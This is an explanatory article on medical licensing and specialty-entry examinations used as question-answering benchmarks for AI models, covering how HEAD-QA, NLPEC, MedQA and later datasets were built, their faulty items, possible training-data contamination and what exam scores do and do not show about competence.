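# Medical licensing examinations as question-answering benchmarks, and doubts about their usefulness

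## Medical licensing examinations and question answering by machine

A medical licensing examination is a test that a person must pass before a public authority will let them practise medicine. These examinations often consist of multiple-choice questions, each with one agreed answer. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have been collecting old questions into datasets and counting how many a program gets right. Some researchers distrust the scores, although they look easy to interpret because questions of the same kind help decide whether people may treat patients. In *Biomedical Question Answering*, a survey of programs that answer questions about biology and medicine, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2021) called the real utility of this work "still questionable".

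### What a licensing examination is for

Research on question answering by machine often uses questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The exam belongs to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the state authorities that grant licences, and to NBME, a testing organisation. Candidates take it in three parts, called Steps, with about a thousand multiple-choice questions in total. According to USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026), Step 1 covers the basic sciences behind disease and treatment, with about 280 multiple-choice questions over a day of roughly eight hours. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge has about 316 questions on caring for patients under supervision. Step 3 covers unsupervised practice and takes two days. It has about 412 questions, plus 13 or 14 computer simulations in which the candidate gets at most 10 or 20 minutes to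 manage a case.

The programme's stated aim is to give licensing authorities reliable information about candidates, so that every doctor who has passed all three Steps has met a common standard. State boards grant the licences, and according to FSMB's *About Physician Licensure*, every board also requires a medical degree and at least one year of postgraduate training, normally a residency, in which a new doctor treats patients under supervision. Some boards require two or three years. Boards also look into a candidate's health and work history, and many check for a criminal record. American students usually take the first two Steps before they graduate and the last one during residency, so senior doctors have watched them work with patients for some time before they finish the examination.

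The USMLE once included a hands-on test, Step 2 Clinical Skills, in which students examined and diagnosed actors posing as patients, according to Texas Medical Association's *USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam Eliminated*. The USMLE's two owners suspended the test in May 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and on 26 January 2021 USMLE (2021) announced that it had stopped work on a revised version and had no plans to bring the test back. David Johnson, interviewed for USMLE's *Discontinuing Step 2 Clinical Skills* (2021), said that the pandemic, the cost and doubts about the test's value all contributed to the decision, with no single factor settling it. The Texas association had wanted the test eliminated, partly because of the expense and trouble to students. USMLE promised that the other Steps would continue to test elements of clinical reasoning and communication, but conceded that these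 were no replacement. The test has not returned, and candidates now take the whole examination at a computer.

### Examinations that rank

Spain's best-known examinations for health graduates, the source of the early dataset HEAD-QA, select candidates for specialist training rather than license them to practise. *Orden SND/854/2026, de 4 de agosto* (Ministerio de Sanidad, 2026) sets the rules for the January 2027 sitting. Candidates in medicine, pharmacy and nursing must already hold a degree that entitles them to practise. The health ministry offers 9,676 training places in medicine, 2,341 in nursing and 377 in pharmacy. Each candidate has four and a half hours to answer 200 questions with four options each. The ministry adds some credit for university marks and ranks candidates by total score, and they choose places in that order. Any examination score above zero is enough to be ranked.

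The Spanish examination controls entry to specialist training, and a doctor who does badly in it remains qualified. It still has a large effect on a doctor's career, because even general practitioners in the public system need specialist training. Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2019) took the questions in *HEAD-QA* from these examinations in six fields: medicine, nursing, pharmacy, psychology, biology and chemistry. They describe the examinations as a way to distinguish among thousands of applicants, many of whom have studied for a year or more.

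HEAD-QA is only loosely a licensing-examination benchmark, because its questions come from Spanish examinations that rank candidates for a limited number of training places. A licensing authority needs to know whether a candidate is above an acceptable minimum, whereas an authority allocating places has to separate good candidates from very good ones and presumably includes some questions that most good candidates get wrong. A program that does well on the Spanish paper has outscored a number of candidates. That may be more impressive than passing a licensing examination, but it does not directly show that the program meets a minimum standard.

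### The parts of an item

Test writers call a question together with its answer options an item. In one short item from HEAD-QA, the candidate has to name the antibiotic of choice for meningitis caused by the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae* serogroup b, choosing from gentamicin, erythromycin, ciprofloxacin and cefotaxime. The question text is the stem. Cefotaxime is the key, the option that the examiners count as correct, and the other three are distractors. A good distractor is plausible to someone who half remembers the subject, which is why all three are real antibiotics.

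Many items in medicine have a longer stem that opens with a vignette, a short description of a patient. One HEAD-QA vignette concerns a 38-year-old bank employee who has smoked 20 cigarettes a day since the age of 21, feels somewhat more tired than usual and is mildly anaemic. The candidate looks at a chest X-ray and picks the most plausible of four diagnoses. Stems in the medicine papers average about 55 words, compared with 11 in biology, and the longest has 308.

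Licensing exam questions are simple to give to a machine. The program receives the stem and the options and picks one option, which the researcher compares with the key. Accuracy is the share of items the program answers correctly, and a program that guesses at random among four options should get about a quarter right. Nobody with medical training has to read the answers. A dataset with a scoring rule like this, which lets researchers compare systems, is a benchmark.

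### Question answering as a research task

Question answering has been a branch of computer science for decades. In *Recent Advances in Automated Question Answering In Biomedical Domain*, Das Baksi (2021) distinguishes it from ordinary document search. A question-answering system is meant to return the answer itself, whereas a search engine returns a list of documents that may contain the answer and that the user has to read. Early programs such as BASEBALL and LUNAR answered questions on narrow subjects, using handwritten rules to turn an English question into a database query.

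A question-answering system would be useful in medicine because doctors constantly have questions and little time. According to research that Das Baksi cites, the published literature could answer roughly half of their questions, but searching for an answer takes about 27 minutes, and doctors rarely search formally. For complex queries, Jin and colleagues cite a figure of four hours of expert time.

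Researchers test these systems under different conditions, and much of the later argument about examinations depends on which condition applies. In one, the system has to find the answer in a supplied passage, as in a reading-comprehension exercise at school. For example, one question in emrQA, a dataset of questions about patients' records, is whether the patient has ever had an abnormal body mass index. The system also receives an extract from the record, in which a doctor has noted an index of 33.4 and the words "Obese, high risk".

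In open-domain question answering, the system receives only the question and must find evidence itself from a source such as Wikipedia or PubMed, the main database of biomedical articles. This search step is called retrieval. For the meningitis question, the system would have to find a text about treating bacterial meningitis before choosing an antibiotic. It can fail by retrieving the wrong texts or by misreading the right one.

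In closed-book answering, the system has no documents to consult and answers from what it learned in training. This became practical with large language models. A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training it to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing. It answers a question by the same kind of prediction, one fragment at a time. Das Baksi observed in 2021 that models such as GPT and T5 could already answer questions with no outside source, and that researchers believed the necessary knowledge was stored in the parameters, where no human can read it. A closed-book answer therefore comes with no source text that a reader could check it against.

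Human candidates work closed-book. Spain's Ministerio de Sanidad, for example, bans books, notes, phones and all watches except plain analogue ones from the examination room. But a model can take the same examination with or without a search engine, so its accuracy means little unless readers know whether it had one.

### The 2021 survey and its doubt

Jin and colleagues sorted biomedical question answering into four kinds by who asks, why, and what sort of answer they expect. The table below follows theirs and gives one example question for each kind.

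| Kind | Main user | Motive for the question | Form of the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | No specific user | Learning about new research | Professional-level | Is the protein papilin secreted? |
| Clinical | Health professionals | Help with decisions about patients | Professional-level | Has this patient ever had an abnormal body mass index? |
| Consumer health | General public | Advice or knowledge | Understandable to a layperson | Who is at risk of Langerhans cell histiocytosis? |
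| Examination | No specific user | Testing biomedical knowledge | Mostly a choice among options | Which antibiotic is best for this form of meningitis? |

Two of the four kinds of question answering, scientific and examination, have no specific user, so the lack of one cannot be the whole reason for doubting examinations. Scientific question answering has likely users, because about 2,700 articles a day were added to the literature database MEDLINE in 2019, and researchers who cannot keep up with them would like a machine that can. In an examination, neither the examiner nor the candidate has a use for a program that answers the questions. The examiner who sets the meningitis item already knows that the answer is cefotaxime and wants to find out whether the candidate knows it. The candidate wants the answer but may not ask a machine for it.

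In subject matter, examination questions are closer to clinical ones than the table suggests. Jin and colleagues report a study by John Ely and others of the questions that doctors ask in practice. The most common type, at 11%, was what the drug of choice is for a given condition, and the meningitis item is a question of this type. Nine of the ten most common types are generic and can be answered without a particular patient's record. At least some examination questions are therefore relevant to what doctors need to know.

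An examination item always has an answer among its options, but a practising doctor has no guarantee that a question has an answer. When the doctors in Ely's study did not pursue a question, the reason they gave most often was doubt that an answer existed.

Jin and colleagues wrote that examination questions demand comprehensive biomedical knowledge. The questions usually come without a passage, they noted, so a system has to find supporting material (texts, images, structured databases) and reason over it. They mentioned HEAD-QA and NLPEC, a dataset from China's examination for pharmacists, as examples. Their point about supporting material does not apply to a large language model that works closed-book, since it does not look for any. They ended their short passage on examinations by calling the real utility of answering the questions questionable. They gave no argument for this doubt,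 which could mean at least three things.

The doubt about usefulness could concern the answering system, and whether anyone would want a program that picks one option out of four or five. The empty cell in the table suggests this reading. The possible users to consider are students, teachers, examiners and perhaps doctors who want to know the drug of choice for a condition.

The doubt could also be about the dataset as a research tool. A dataset can be valuable to researchers even if no patient, doctor or student ever uses the programs they test on it. Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez defended HEAD-QA on this ground. The programs they tried did better than blind guessing but far worse than human candidates, and they took the gap as evidence of the dataset's "usefulness as a benchmark". This argument holds only as long as the gap lasts. There is also an economic case for using examination questions.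 Most systems of that period needed large amounts of data, but Jin and colleagues complain that expert annotation is prohibitively expensive, so datasets made by experts hold a few thousand questions at most. Examination boards have already paid experts to write the questions and agree on the answer keys, though the USMLE relies on several hundred volunteers, and at least two committees appraise each of its questions.

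The doubt could also concern the score as evidence of competence. This reading has the most at stake, because people outside the research field are likely to take "passed the medical licensing examination" to mean "could work as a doctor". A benchmark can rank programs correctly without showing much about how any of them would treat a patient, and a program can be a helpful study aid without being fit for clinical work. For human candidates, considerable evidence from outside the examination supports the inference from score to competence. A state board that considers a USMLE result also knows that the candidate has a medical degree and at least a year of supervised clinical work. A program with the same result has neither, so the inference rests on the score alone.

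## How examination papers are turned into datasets

A program's score on an examination benchmark depends on which items the builders collected and how they processed them. Examiners write a paper for candidates who see the same pictures and answer the questions in order. A dataset builder splits the paper into separate records, each containing one item's stem, options and correct answer. This process can drop pictures, formulas and references between questions.

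Most builders also split their records into three sets. Researchers train a program on the training set, compare versions of it on the development set and take the final score from the test set. A program that has already seen a test question may remember the answer, so the test set has to be kept separate. HEAD-QA, NLPEC and MedQA, which all appeared in 2019 or 2020, each separate the test set in a different way.

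### HEAD-QA: the ministry's own papers

Spain's health ministry publishes its specialty-entry exam papers as PDF files, and Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez collected the papers from 2013 to 2017 in six fields. They left out radiophysics because its equations were hard to extract. They also removed questions that the examiners had declared invalid after the exam. That left 6,765 questions, spread almost evenly over the fields. Each record holds the question, the options, the number of the correct option and, where the question refers to a picture, a link to the image file.

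Questions from this source have a known author and an official answer key. Candidates have also gone over them, and because their careers depend on the result, they have good reason to dispute any question with two defensible answers. The ministry withdraws at least some of the bad questions before anyone builds a dataset from the papers.

Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez divided the items by year. The papers of 2013 and 2014 became the training set (2,657 items), those of 2015 the development set (1,366), and those of 2016 and 2017 the test set (2,742). They did not divide the items at random, as many builders do to keep accidental patterns in the data from favouring one set, because the examiners already try to balance each paper. A random division would also have made comparison with human results impossible, because the official results describe whole papers. Dividing by year let them compare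 their best program's marks for 2016 with the pass mark and with the average of the ten best candidates. The comparison is still slightly inexact, because the last ten questions of each human paper are reserves.

Splitting the papers by year leaves a small training set. The training questions also come from the 2013 and 2014 papers, which offered five options per question, while the test questions come from later papers, which offered four. This difference probably matters little to a program that scores each option separately, as most did at the time.

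Most question-answering programs of the period worked only in English, so Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez translated the whole dataset with Google's translation service. They then checked 60 random questions with their answers. Two fluent speakers of both languages gave average marks of 4.35 and 4.71 out of 5 for preservation of meaning, and a native English speaker gave 4 out of 5 for fluency. Disease names were mostly translated well, but molecular formulas often contained errors, partly because the conversion from PDF had already damaged them. The check covered less than 1% of the items, and a high average is compatible with a few serious errors, such as a mistranslated "except" that makes the answer key wrong.

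About 14% of the medicine questions refer to a picture. HEAD-QA includes the image files, but Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez did not use them in their tests. In the item about the bank employee who smokes, for example, a program that receives only the text has to choose between Hodgkin's disease, a fungal infection, sarcoidosis and lung cancer without the X-ray that the question asks about.

Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025), in *HEAD-QA v2*, extended the collection to ten years of papers, from 2013 to 2022. It now has 12,751 items, about 1.9 times the original number. For each examination the ministry supplies a PDF in two columns, a separate file of correct answers and, where needed, a folder of numbered images. The pipeline runs as follows:

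1. Convert the PDF to plain text while keeping the two-column layout.
2. Attach the images automatically, which is possible because the questions concerned begin by stating the number of their image.
3. Drop every question for which the ministry gives no official answer.
4. Correct remaining errors by hand, and rewrite chemical formulas in SMILES, a notation that spells out a molecule as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO).
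5. Store the records in a compressed format, each labelled with its year, field and paper.

The fourth step fixes a known weakness of the first version, but images remain a problem. The new version has 334 items with images, 298 from medicine papers and 36 from the four most recent nursing papers, and Correa-Guillén and colleagues again left the images out of their tests.

For the English version, Correa-Guillén and colleagues replaced Google's service with Llama 3.1, a small open language model from Meta, and tested three prompts. Automatic checks looked for empty text, the wrong number of options, faulty numbering, and cases where the model had tried to answer the question or comment on it instead of translating it. The best prompt left 28 faulty outputs and the worst 186. When several translations of a question passed, a fixed rule chose one, and the researchers discarded questions with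 no valid translation. The automatic checks would miss a wrong drug name. People also read a random sample of the English version, but not of the Italian, Galician and Russian versions, for lack of resources.

### NLPEC: official questions for the test, practice questions for training

In *Towards Medical Machine Reading Comprehension with Structural Knowledge and Plain Text*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) built the NLPEC dataset from China's national licensing examination for pharmacists. Candidates must score at least 60% to pass, and fewer than 14.2% did so in 2018. In one question, a 27-year-old woman has had chronic hepatitis B for three years, and the candidate must choose the preferred first antiviral treatment from five drugs. The correct answer is entecavir.

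The test set comes from the comprehensive pharmacy knowledge and skills part of the official examinations of 2015 to 2019. Li and colleagues excluded questions with more than one correct answer, which left 550 questions with five options each. That is far too few to train a program on, so they gathered over 24,000 more from the internet and from exercise books. They removed duplicates and incomplete questions, such as those without an answer, and divided the rest at random into a training set and a development set.

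Exercise books tend to reprint old examination questions, sometimes with small changes. Li and colleagues therefore also removed any practice question that was nearly identical to a test item. They measured similarity by edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. They set the limit at 0.1, which presumably means a change to fewer than one character in ten. This left 18,703 training items and 2,500 development items. The filter catches a question in which only the patient's age has changed but would miss one that a textbook author had reworded, so the training set may still contain close variants of some test items.

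The practice questions used for training and development also differ from the official test questions. Their stems average about 17 words, while the official stems average about 43. Li and colleagues' best system answered 71.1% of the development questions correctly but only 61.8% of the official ones. Testing it only on practice questions would have given a score close to the higher figure.

Leaving out the multiple-answer questions simplifies scoring, since a program is either right or wrong on each item, but human candidates have to answer those questions too. A score on NLPEC therefore covers only the single-answer questions in one part of the pharmacists' examination, although Li and colleagues compared it with the 60% that a candidate needs overall.

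### MedQA: question banks from the web

The largest of the three early datasets, and the one that later researchers have used most, is MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled 61,097 questions for the licensing examinations of three places: 12,723 in English for the United States, 34,251 in simplified Chinese for mainland China and 14,123 in traditional Chinese for Taiwan. (Di Jin, who led this work, is not the Jin of the 2021 survey.)

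The three parts have different origins. For Taiwan, the team downloaded papers from the government's examination website and converted them to text with character-recognition software. For the other two, they wrote programs that copied questions from online question banks. The American questions came from Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, companies that help students prepare for the USMLE, and the mainland Chinese questions came from the training company Offcn. Jin, Pan and colleagues state that they included both real examinations and mock tests. The American part seems to consist largely of practice questions in the style of the USMLE.

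The economic case for using examination questions depends on examination boards having already paid for them. This holds for Spain's papers, Taiwan's papers and the 550 test items of NLPEC. The case is weaker for the American part of MedQA, because a private company wrote and checked those questions, by a process that the dataset's builders do not describe. Companies that sell questions to students do have a reason to correct mistakes, since students will complain about a wrong answer key.

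The team removed duplicates and then randomly split each part into 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. The American test set has 1,273 items, and companies that announce a score "on MedQA" usually mean a score on this set.

To stay within fair use, the doctrine in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission, Jin, Pan and colleagues also altered the questions. They shuffled the options of each item and, in the American and mainland Chinese parts, deleted one wrong option at random, so that every item has four. The deletion raises the score expected from guessing. It can also make questions easier in another way, because a good item often depends on one tempting distractor. Where an item has four distractors, a random deletion removes the most tempting one a quarter of the time, and the question may then be much easier than its writer intended.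 A version with five options is also in use. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested models on it in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, so two scores "on MedQA" may come from different versions of the same questions.

The random division has its own drawbacks. Question banks usually test an important fact several times in different words. Removing duplicates leaves these reworded questions in place, and Jin, Pan and colleagues report no filter for near-copies like the one Li and colleagues applied. Because the division is random, MedQA's training set also contains questions by the same writers as those in the test set. No group of people has ever sat the 1,273 test items as a paper. Jin, Pan and colleagues gave no human score for comparison because, they said, candidates vary too much, with the best students earning almost full marks and the worst failing.

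### The datasets compared

| | HEAD-QA | HEAD-QA v2 | NLPEC | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Spanish health ministry, papers of 2013–2017 | Spanish health ministry, papers of 2013–2022 | Chinese pharmacists' examination of 2015–2019, internet, exercise books | United States and mainland China: preparation companies' websites; Taiwan: government website |
| Official or mock | Official | Official | Test items official; the rest from practice material | Taiwan official; otherwise real and mock together |
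| Items | 6,765 | 12,751 | 21,753 | 61,097, of which 12,723 for the United States |
| Options per item | Five in 2013–2014, then four | Five in 2013–2014, then four | Five | Four, after deletion of one distractor from American and mainland Chinese items |
| Division | By year | Items labelled by year | Official items for testing; the rest at random | At random, 80/10/10 |
| Images | Included, for about 14% of medicine items | Included, for 334 items | Text only | Missing, though some questions refer to them |
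| Language | Spanish, with machine translation into English | Spanish, with machine translation into English, Italian, Galician and Russian | Chinese | English, simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese |

Official sources provide a limited number of questions, so Li and colleagues and Jin, Pan and colleagues used practice material to get enough training examples. Current language models have already learned most of their medical knowledge before researchers use them, so testing one does not require a large training set. For testing, a few hundred official questions with a known history are arguably more useful than ten thousand of uncertain origin.

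### Later datasets

Other countries followed with their own datasets, most of which resemble one of the early three. India's MedMCQA (2022) is much bigger, with about 194,000 questions in 21 subjects according to *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30 medical benchmarks. The questions come from entrance examinations for postgraduate medical training held between 1991 and 2022, and from mock tests written by medical professionals. MedMCQA therefore resembles HEAD-QA in using specialty-entry examinations and MedQA in mixing real and mock questions. Its questions average 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 117 in the American part of MedQA.

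Correa-Guillén and colleagues describe HEAD-QA as a forerunner of MLEC-QA, a Chinese dataset from 2021, and FrenchMedMCQA, a French dataset from 2022 that uses pharmacy examinations. Later Chinese datasets include CMExam and CMBExam, and the Korean dataset KorMedMCQA uses the licensing examinations of several health professions.

A second group built CareQA from Spain's examinations of 2020 to 2024. The dataset covers the same six fields as HEAD-QA and includes an English translation by the language model GPT-4. The group also made a version without answer options, for which another language model rephrased the questions and people checked the result. The 2020 to 2022 papers are also in HEAD-QA v2. Warner and colleagues include both CareQA and HEAD-QA v2 in their collection, so an average over it counts some Spanish papers twice.

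### Questions that lost their pictures

The easiest fault to spot in these datasets is a question that refers to something the program never receives. Ren and colleagues print five examples from MedQA. One asks about a patient's heart using a pressure-volume loop "shown" beside a normal one. Another asks what symptoms a man would have had from damage to the part of the spinal cord "indicated by the arrow". A third describes a boy with sickle-cell disease and asks which numbered zone on a slide of the spleen accounts for a risk of infection. Ren and colleagues call such omissions "significant and prevalent" but give no count.

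Warner and colleagues had a practising physician read samples from several datasets, and the physician found that some MedQA questions also depend on missing material. One asks what other finding is likely in a woman embarrassed by her fingernails, but the photograph of them is missing. Another begins with an instruction to refer to "the summary above", which is the abstract of a study on lymphoma. This question evidently belonged to a group that shared the abstract in the question bank, and the abstract was lost when the builders split the group into separate records.

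Some questions can be answered even though they refer to missing material, and here the auditors seem a little too strict. The lymphoma question includes the finding that keeping to treatment nearly halved the risk in patients with low immune-cell counts but made no difference in patients with higher counts, and asks what explains the difference. A statistics student would recognise this as effect modification, in which a third factor changes the strength of an effect, without reading the summary. One of the five examples from Ren and colleagues concerns a man who takes the heart drug amiodarone and has developed breathlessness, a dry cough and crackling sounds in both lungs. Amiodarone is known to scar the lungs, so a candidate can predict the result of the breathing test without the chest X-ray. The spinal cord question, however, cannot be answered without its arrow.

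Careless transcription is more of a problem in the Indian questions. In one MedMCQA item about the right blade angle for cleaning teeth, the four options are "A", "B", "C" and "D", with nothing after the letters. Another asks in which condition "blockers" are indicated, and the physician thought the writer meant beta-blockers. A third asks for the concentration of the eye drug tropicamide and offers four numbers without units. Warner and colleagues give no rates for any dataset, so their examples show that such items exist but not how common they are.

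The physician also objected to two questions in CareQA, which come from official papers. One describes a feverish diabetic patient with a large, painful swelling beside the anus and dying skin over it, and the answer marked correct is surgical drainage. The physician agreed with that answer but noted that the patient should also have antibiotics, and no option offers both. An examiner could reply that the question asks for the treatment of choice and that drainage comes first. Official questions evidently have faults too, though this one is minor compared with a question whose options are blank.

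### Who wrote the questions, and are the keys right?

A wrong answer key is harder to spot than a missing picture, so readers have to rely largely on the care of whoever wrote the question. Alwakeel, Nagori and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Medicine*, a short critique by clinicians and researchers at Duke University, object that nobody can judge this care for MedQA, because the commercial websites its questions came from give no detailed account of who wrote them or how they were checked. They contrast this with the American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies specialists and has a task force of item writers, mentors and an approval committee for each subspecialty examination. They raise the same objection to MedMCQA, and add that it is unclear whether its supposedly real Indian examination questions are genuine or how they became public.

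This central complaint is fair, but some of the supporting details are weaker. Alwakeel and colleagues write that only 300 of the American questions came from material provided by the examination company. They cite the 2021 journal version of the MedQA paper, whereas the 2020 preprint gives no such figure and lists only the three preparation companies. Alwakeel and colleagues also say that one of the examples printed with MedQA has a medically incorrect answer, but they don't identify it.

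Two medical experts looked for support for the answers to 100 American questions in the 18 medical textbooks chosen by Jin, Pan and colleagues. For 88 of the questions, they found enough to reach the correct answer. The other 12 may have had correct keys that the books did not cover. Jin, Pan and colleagues had also built a search program to find relevant paragraphs in the textbooks, and two doctors judged whether the 25 paragraphs it returned for each question were enough to answer it. In a sample of 100 American questions, they were not enough for 76%. Since the experts found support in the books for most questions, this figure shows that the search program was poor.

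### How many items are faulty?

The best estimate comes from *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), in which Google researchers present Med-Gemini, a family of language models adapted to medicine. They had 18 American primary care physicians relabel all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set, with at least three physicians for each question. The physicians spent an average of just over four minutes on each question.

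Each doctor answered in two steps, because seeing the official key first may bias a doctor towards agreeing with it. In the first step, the doctor saw the question and the four options and chose one, several or none. The doctor also reported whether the question referred to missing information, such as a figure or a laboratory result, and whether having it would change the answer. In the second step, the doctor saw the official key and could revise the answer. The researchers counted a key as a likely error if a doctor's final answer did not include it, and a question as ambiguous if the final answer included more than one option.

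Because doctors disagree, the researchers combined their judgements by vote. For each question, they drew a random committee of three from the doctors who had rated it, took a vote, and repeated this a thousand times. When the vote had to be unanimous, an average of 3.8% of the questions lacked information, 2.9% probably had a wrong answer key and 0.7% were ambiguous. If these groups do not overlap, that is about 94 of the 1,273 questions. If a majority had been enough, the researchers would have discarded up to 20.9%.

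Part of the large gap between these totals comes from how the committees were formed, because the same doctor could be drawn for more than one seat. Suppose a question has three ratings. If only one of the three doctors objects to it, a majority of the committee still objects in 7 of 27 possible draws. If two object, the committee objects unanimously in 8 of 27. The majority figure therefore includes some questions that only one doctor objected to, and is probably too high as an estimate of faulty items. The unanimous figure is more believable, but it can also include questions that one of the doctors did not object to.

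The doctors were not a perfect standard. The options they chose overlapped by only about 50% on average before they saw the answer key, and by about 75% afterwards. They were general practitioners answering questions from many specialties, with no instruction to look anything up, and some of them must have been wrong. Objections the doctors maintained after seeing the key deserve some weight, but a few of the "wrong keys" are probably the doctors' mistakes. The opposite error is likely too, since some doctors may have accepted an official answer that they had been right to doubt.

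The researchers then recalculated Med-Gemini's score without the questions that the committees had unanimously found to be missing information or labelled with the wrong answer, and its accuracy rose from 91.1% to 91.8%. They noted that the model's mistakes were disproportionately common among these faulty questions, as one would expect.

The small size of the rise is more surprising. The removed questions made up nearly 7% of the test, so if Med-Gemini had got them all wrong, removing them would have lifted its accuracy to about 98%. A rise of only 0.7 points implies that it gave the official answer to roughly four in five of the questions that the doctors considered faulty. Some of these were no doubt answerable without the missing picture, and in others the official answer may have been right after all. But Google's researchers had also trained the model on MedQA's training set, which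 comes from the same question banks, and a model can learn the question writers' habits as well as the medicine. Its training data may also have included some of the test questions, copied from elsewhere on the web.

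## Why the questions demand broad biomedical knowledge

Most items in these datasets are sound, and answering them takes a great deal of medical knowledge. A test's breadth is the number of fields it samples, its depth is the detail it requires within one field, and reasoning is combining facts to reach an answer that none of them gives alone. A test can have a lot of one and little of the others. The HEAD-QA item about the antibiotic for meningitis is shallow because it requires only one fact, but a test of 200 such items from 20 specialties would still be broad. A single item can also draw on several fields.

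### A worked example: the girl with Hirschsprung disease

One medicine item in HEAD-QA concerns a 13-year-old girl who had an operation for Hirschsprung disease when she was three months old. The candidate has to choose the tumour she is more likely to have: abdominal neuroblastoma, Wilms tumour, mesoblastic nephroma or familial medullary thyroid carcinoma. The stem contains no symptoms or test results and does not mention the thyroid. The medical literature nevertheless points to the thyroid carcinoma, by the following steps:

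1. Babies with Hirschsprung disease lack nerve cells in the last part of the bowel. These cells descend from the neural crest, a group of cells that migrate through the embryo. According to Schierz, Cimador and colleagues (2020), in *Total colonic aganglionosis and cleft palate in a newborn*, the disease results from defects in the development of these cells, and a gene called RET has a central role.
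2. RET holds the instructions for a receptor, a protein in the cell's outer membrane that passes on signals. Löf Granström, Cohn-Cedermark and Wester (2020), in *The overall risk of malignancies is not increased in patients with Hirschsprung disease*, cite RET mutations in half of the cases that run in families and in 15–20% of the others.
3. Inherited RET mutations also cause multiple endocrine neoplasia type 2 (MEN2), a syndrome of tumours in the hormone-producing glands. Nearly all patients with MEN2 develop medullary thyroid carcinoma, a cancer of the thyroid cells that make the hormone calcitonin.
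4. Some mutations can cause both diseases. An online reference work on inherited disorders, GeneReviews' *Multiple Endocrine Neoplasia Type 2*, lists four positions in the gene where this happens. More than half of the families with the purely familial form of the thyroid cancer have a mutation at one of these positions.

The candidate also has to rule out the wrong answers. Wilms tumour and mesoblastic nephroma are kidney tumours of young children, and neither has a well-known link to Hirschsprung disease. Neuroblastoma is more plausible because it also arises from the neural crest, but it mostly affects children under five, so the girl's age makes it less likely.

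A general reader cannot infer the answer, and might wrongly choose the only option containing the word "abdominal" because Hirschsprung disease affects the bowel. A better-informed reader could also go wrong, because Hirschsprung disease normally results from an underactive RET receptor and the thyroid cancer from an overactive one, so one mutation would not be expected to cause both. *Systematic structure-based analysis of RET variants in MEN2A and Hirschsprung's disease* offers an explanation. The mutations make the receptor unstable, so cells have less of it. They also leave one of its building blocks, a cysteine, without a partner. Two receptors can then bond through their spare cysteines and stay switched on, and enough of these pairs survive to cause cancer later in life.

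Few candidates work through all this in an examination. Many have presumably memorised that Hirschsprung disease and medullary thyroid carcinoma are associated, so they need only that fact to answer the question. The same question can therefore test reasoning in one candidate and recall in another.

The association is real, but few patients have both diseases. Löf Granström and colleagues traced 739 Swedish patients with Hirschsprung disease through the national cancer register and found no medullary thyroid carcinoma. The patients' median age was 19 and the oldest was 49, so some may still develop it. An earlier Finnish study that they cite found it in two men, aged 34 and 37, who both had RET mutations. One of the Swedish patients had a ganglioneuroblastoma, a close relative of the first option. The girl in the question almost certainly has none of the four tumours, but the examiners are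 testing whether the candidate has learned the link.

The link is still worth learning, because doctors who find the mutation can remove the thyroid before cancer develops. *Multiple endocrine neoplasia 2A presenting in a family* (Johns, Vuong and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient with a family history of Hirschsprung disease whose doctors were investigating an adrenal growth found by chance. The patient had both an adrenal tumour and medullary thyroid carcinoma.

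### What the examiners ask for

HEAD-QA's six fields differ in style as well as subject. The average question stem is 55 words long in medicine, 29 in nursing, 22 in psychology, 18 in pharmacy, 16 in chemistry and 11 in biology. The longer stems often describe a patient, while the shorter ones tend to be factual questions. The subjects go well beyond disease. One psychology item is about how extraverts differ from introverts in research based on Hans Eysenck's theory of personality, and Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez mention others on how to deal with patients in stressful situations.

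A program tested on all of HEAD-QA faces a broader examination than any Spanish graduate, because no human candidate has to sit all six papers. The same applies to CMExam, a dataset of 68,119 questions from China's medical licensing examination. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) divides its test questions among seven disciplines, including dentistry, pharmacy and traditional Chinese medicine. Two medical professionals defined four areas of competency: medical fundamentals (the largest), diagnosis, treatment, and public health law and ethics. GPT-4 proposed a label for each question, and medical professionals checked it. About a third of the test questions fit none of the 27 disease groups in the World Health Organization's international classification, so much of the examination is not about any particular disease.

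Li and colleagues sorted the official pharmacy questions in NLPEC by the kind of thinking they require, labelling them as conceptual knowledge, situational analysis or logical reasoning. Their counts add up to 547, three short of the full test set, a difference they do not explain. One of their examples is about the meaning of "p.c." on a prescription (after meals, from the Latin *post cibum*). Another is how much 95% ethanol a pharmacist needs to make 1,000 ml of 70% ethanol. The answer is 1,000 × 70 / 95, or about 737 ml, and the calculation requires no medical knowledge.

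Jin, Pan and colleagues used a simpler division for MedQA, separating questions that ask for a single piece of knowledge, such as which symptom belongs to schizophrenia, from those that describe a patient. They applied it to 100 questions drawn at random from each of the three parts of MedQA. *Large Language Models Leverage External Knowledge to Extend Clinical Insight* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) similarly divides 494 questions from China's 2022 medical licensing examination. It reports accuracy separately for the two types, and the percentages are possible only if 181 were knowledge questions and 313 were patient cases.

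| Questions | Number sorted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NLPEC, official items | 547 | 279 conceptual, 226 logical, 42 situational |
| MedQA, United States | 100 | 2 single-fact, 98 patient cases |
| MedQA, mainland China | 100 | 75 single-fact, 25 patient cases |
| MedQA, Taiwan | 100 | 69 single-fact, 31 patient cases |
| China's 2022 examination | 494 | 181 knowledge, 313 patient cases |

For mainland China, patient cases make up a quarter of the MedQA sample but 63% of the 2022 examination. The examination may have changed over the years, the two teams may have defined patient cases differently, or the mock tests included in MedQA may have contained many short questions. In any case, the mix of questions in a dataset can differ from the mix that real candidates face.

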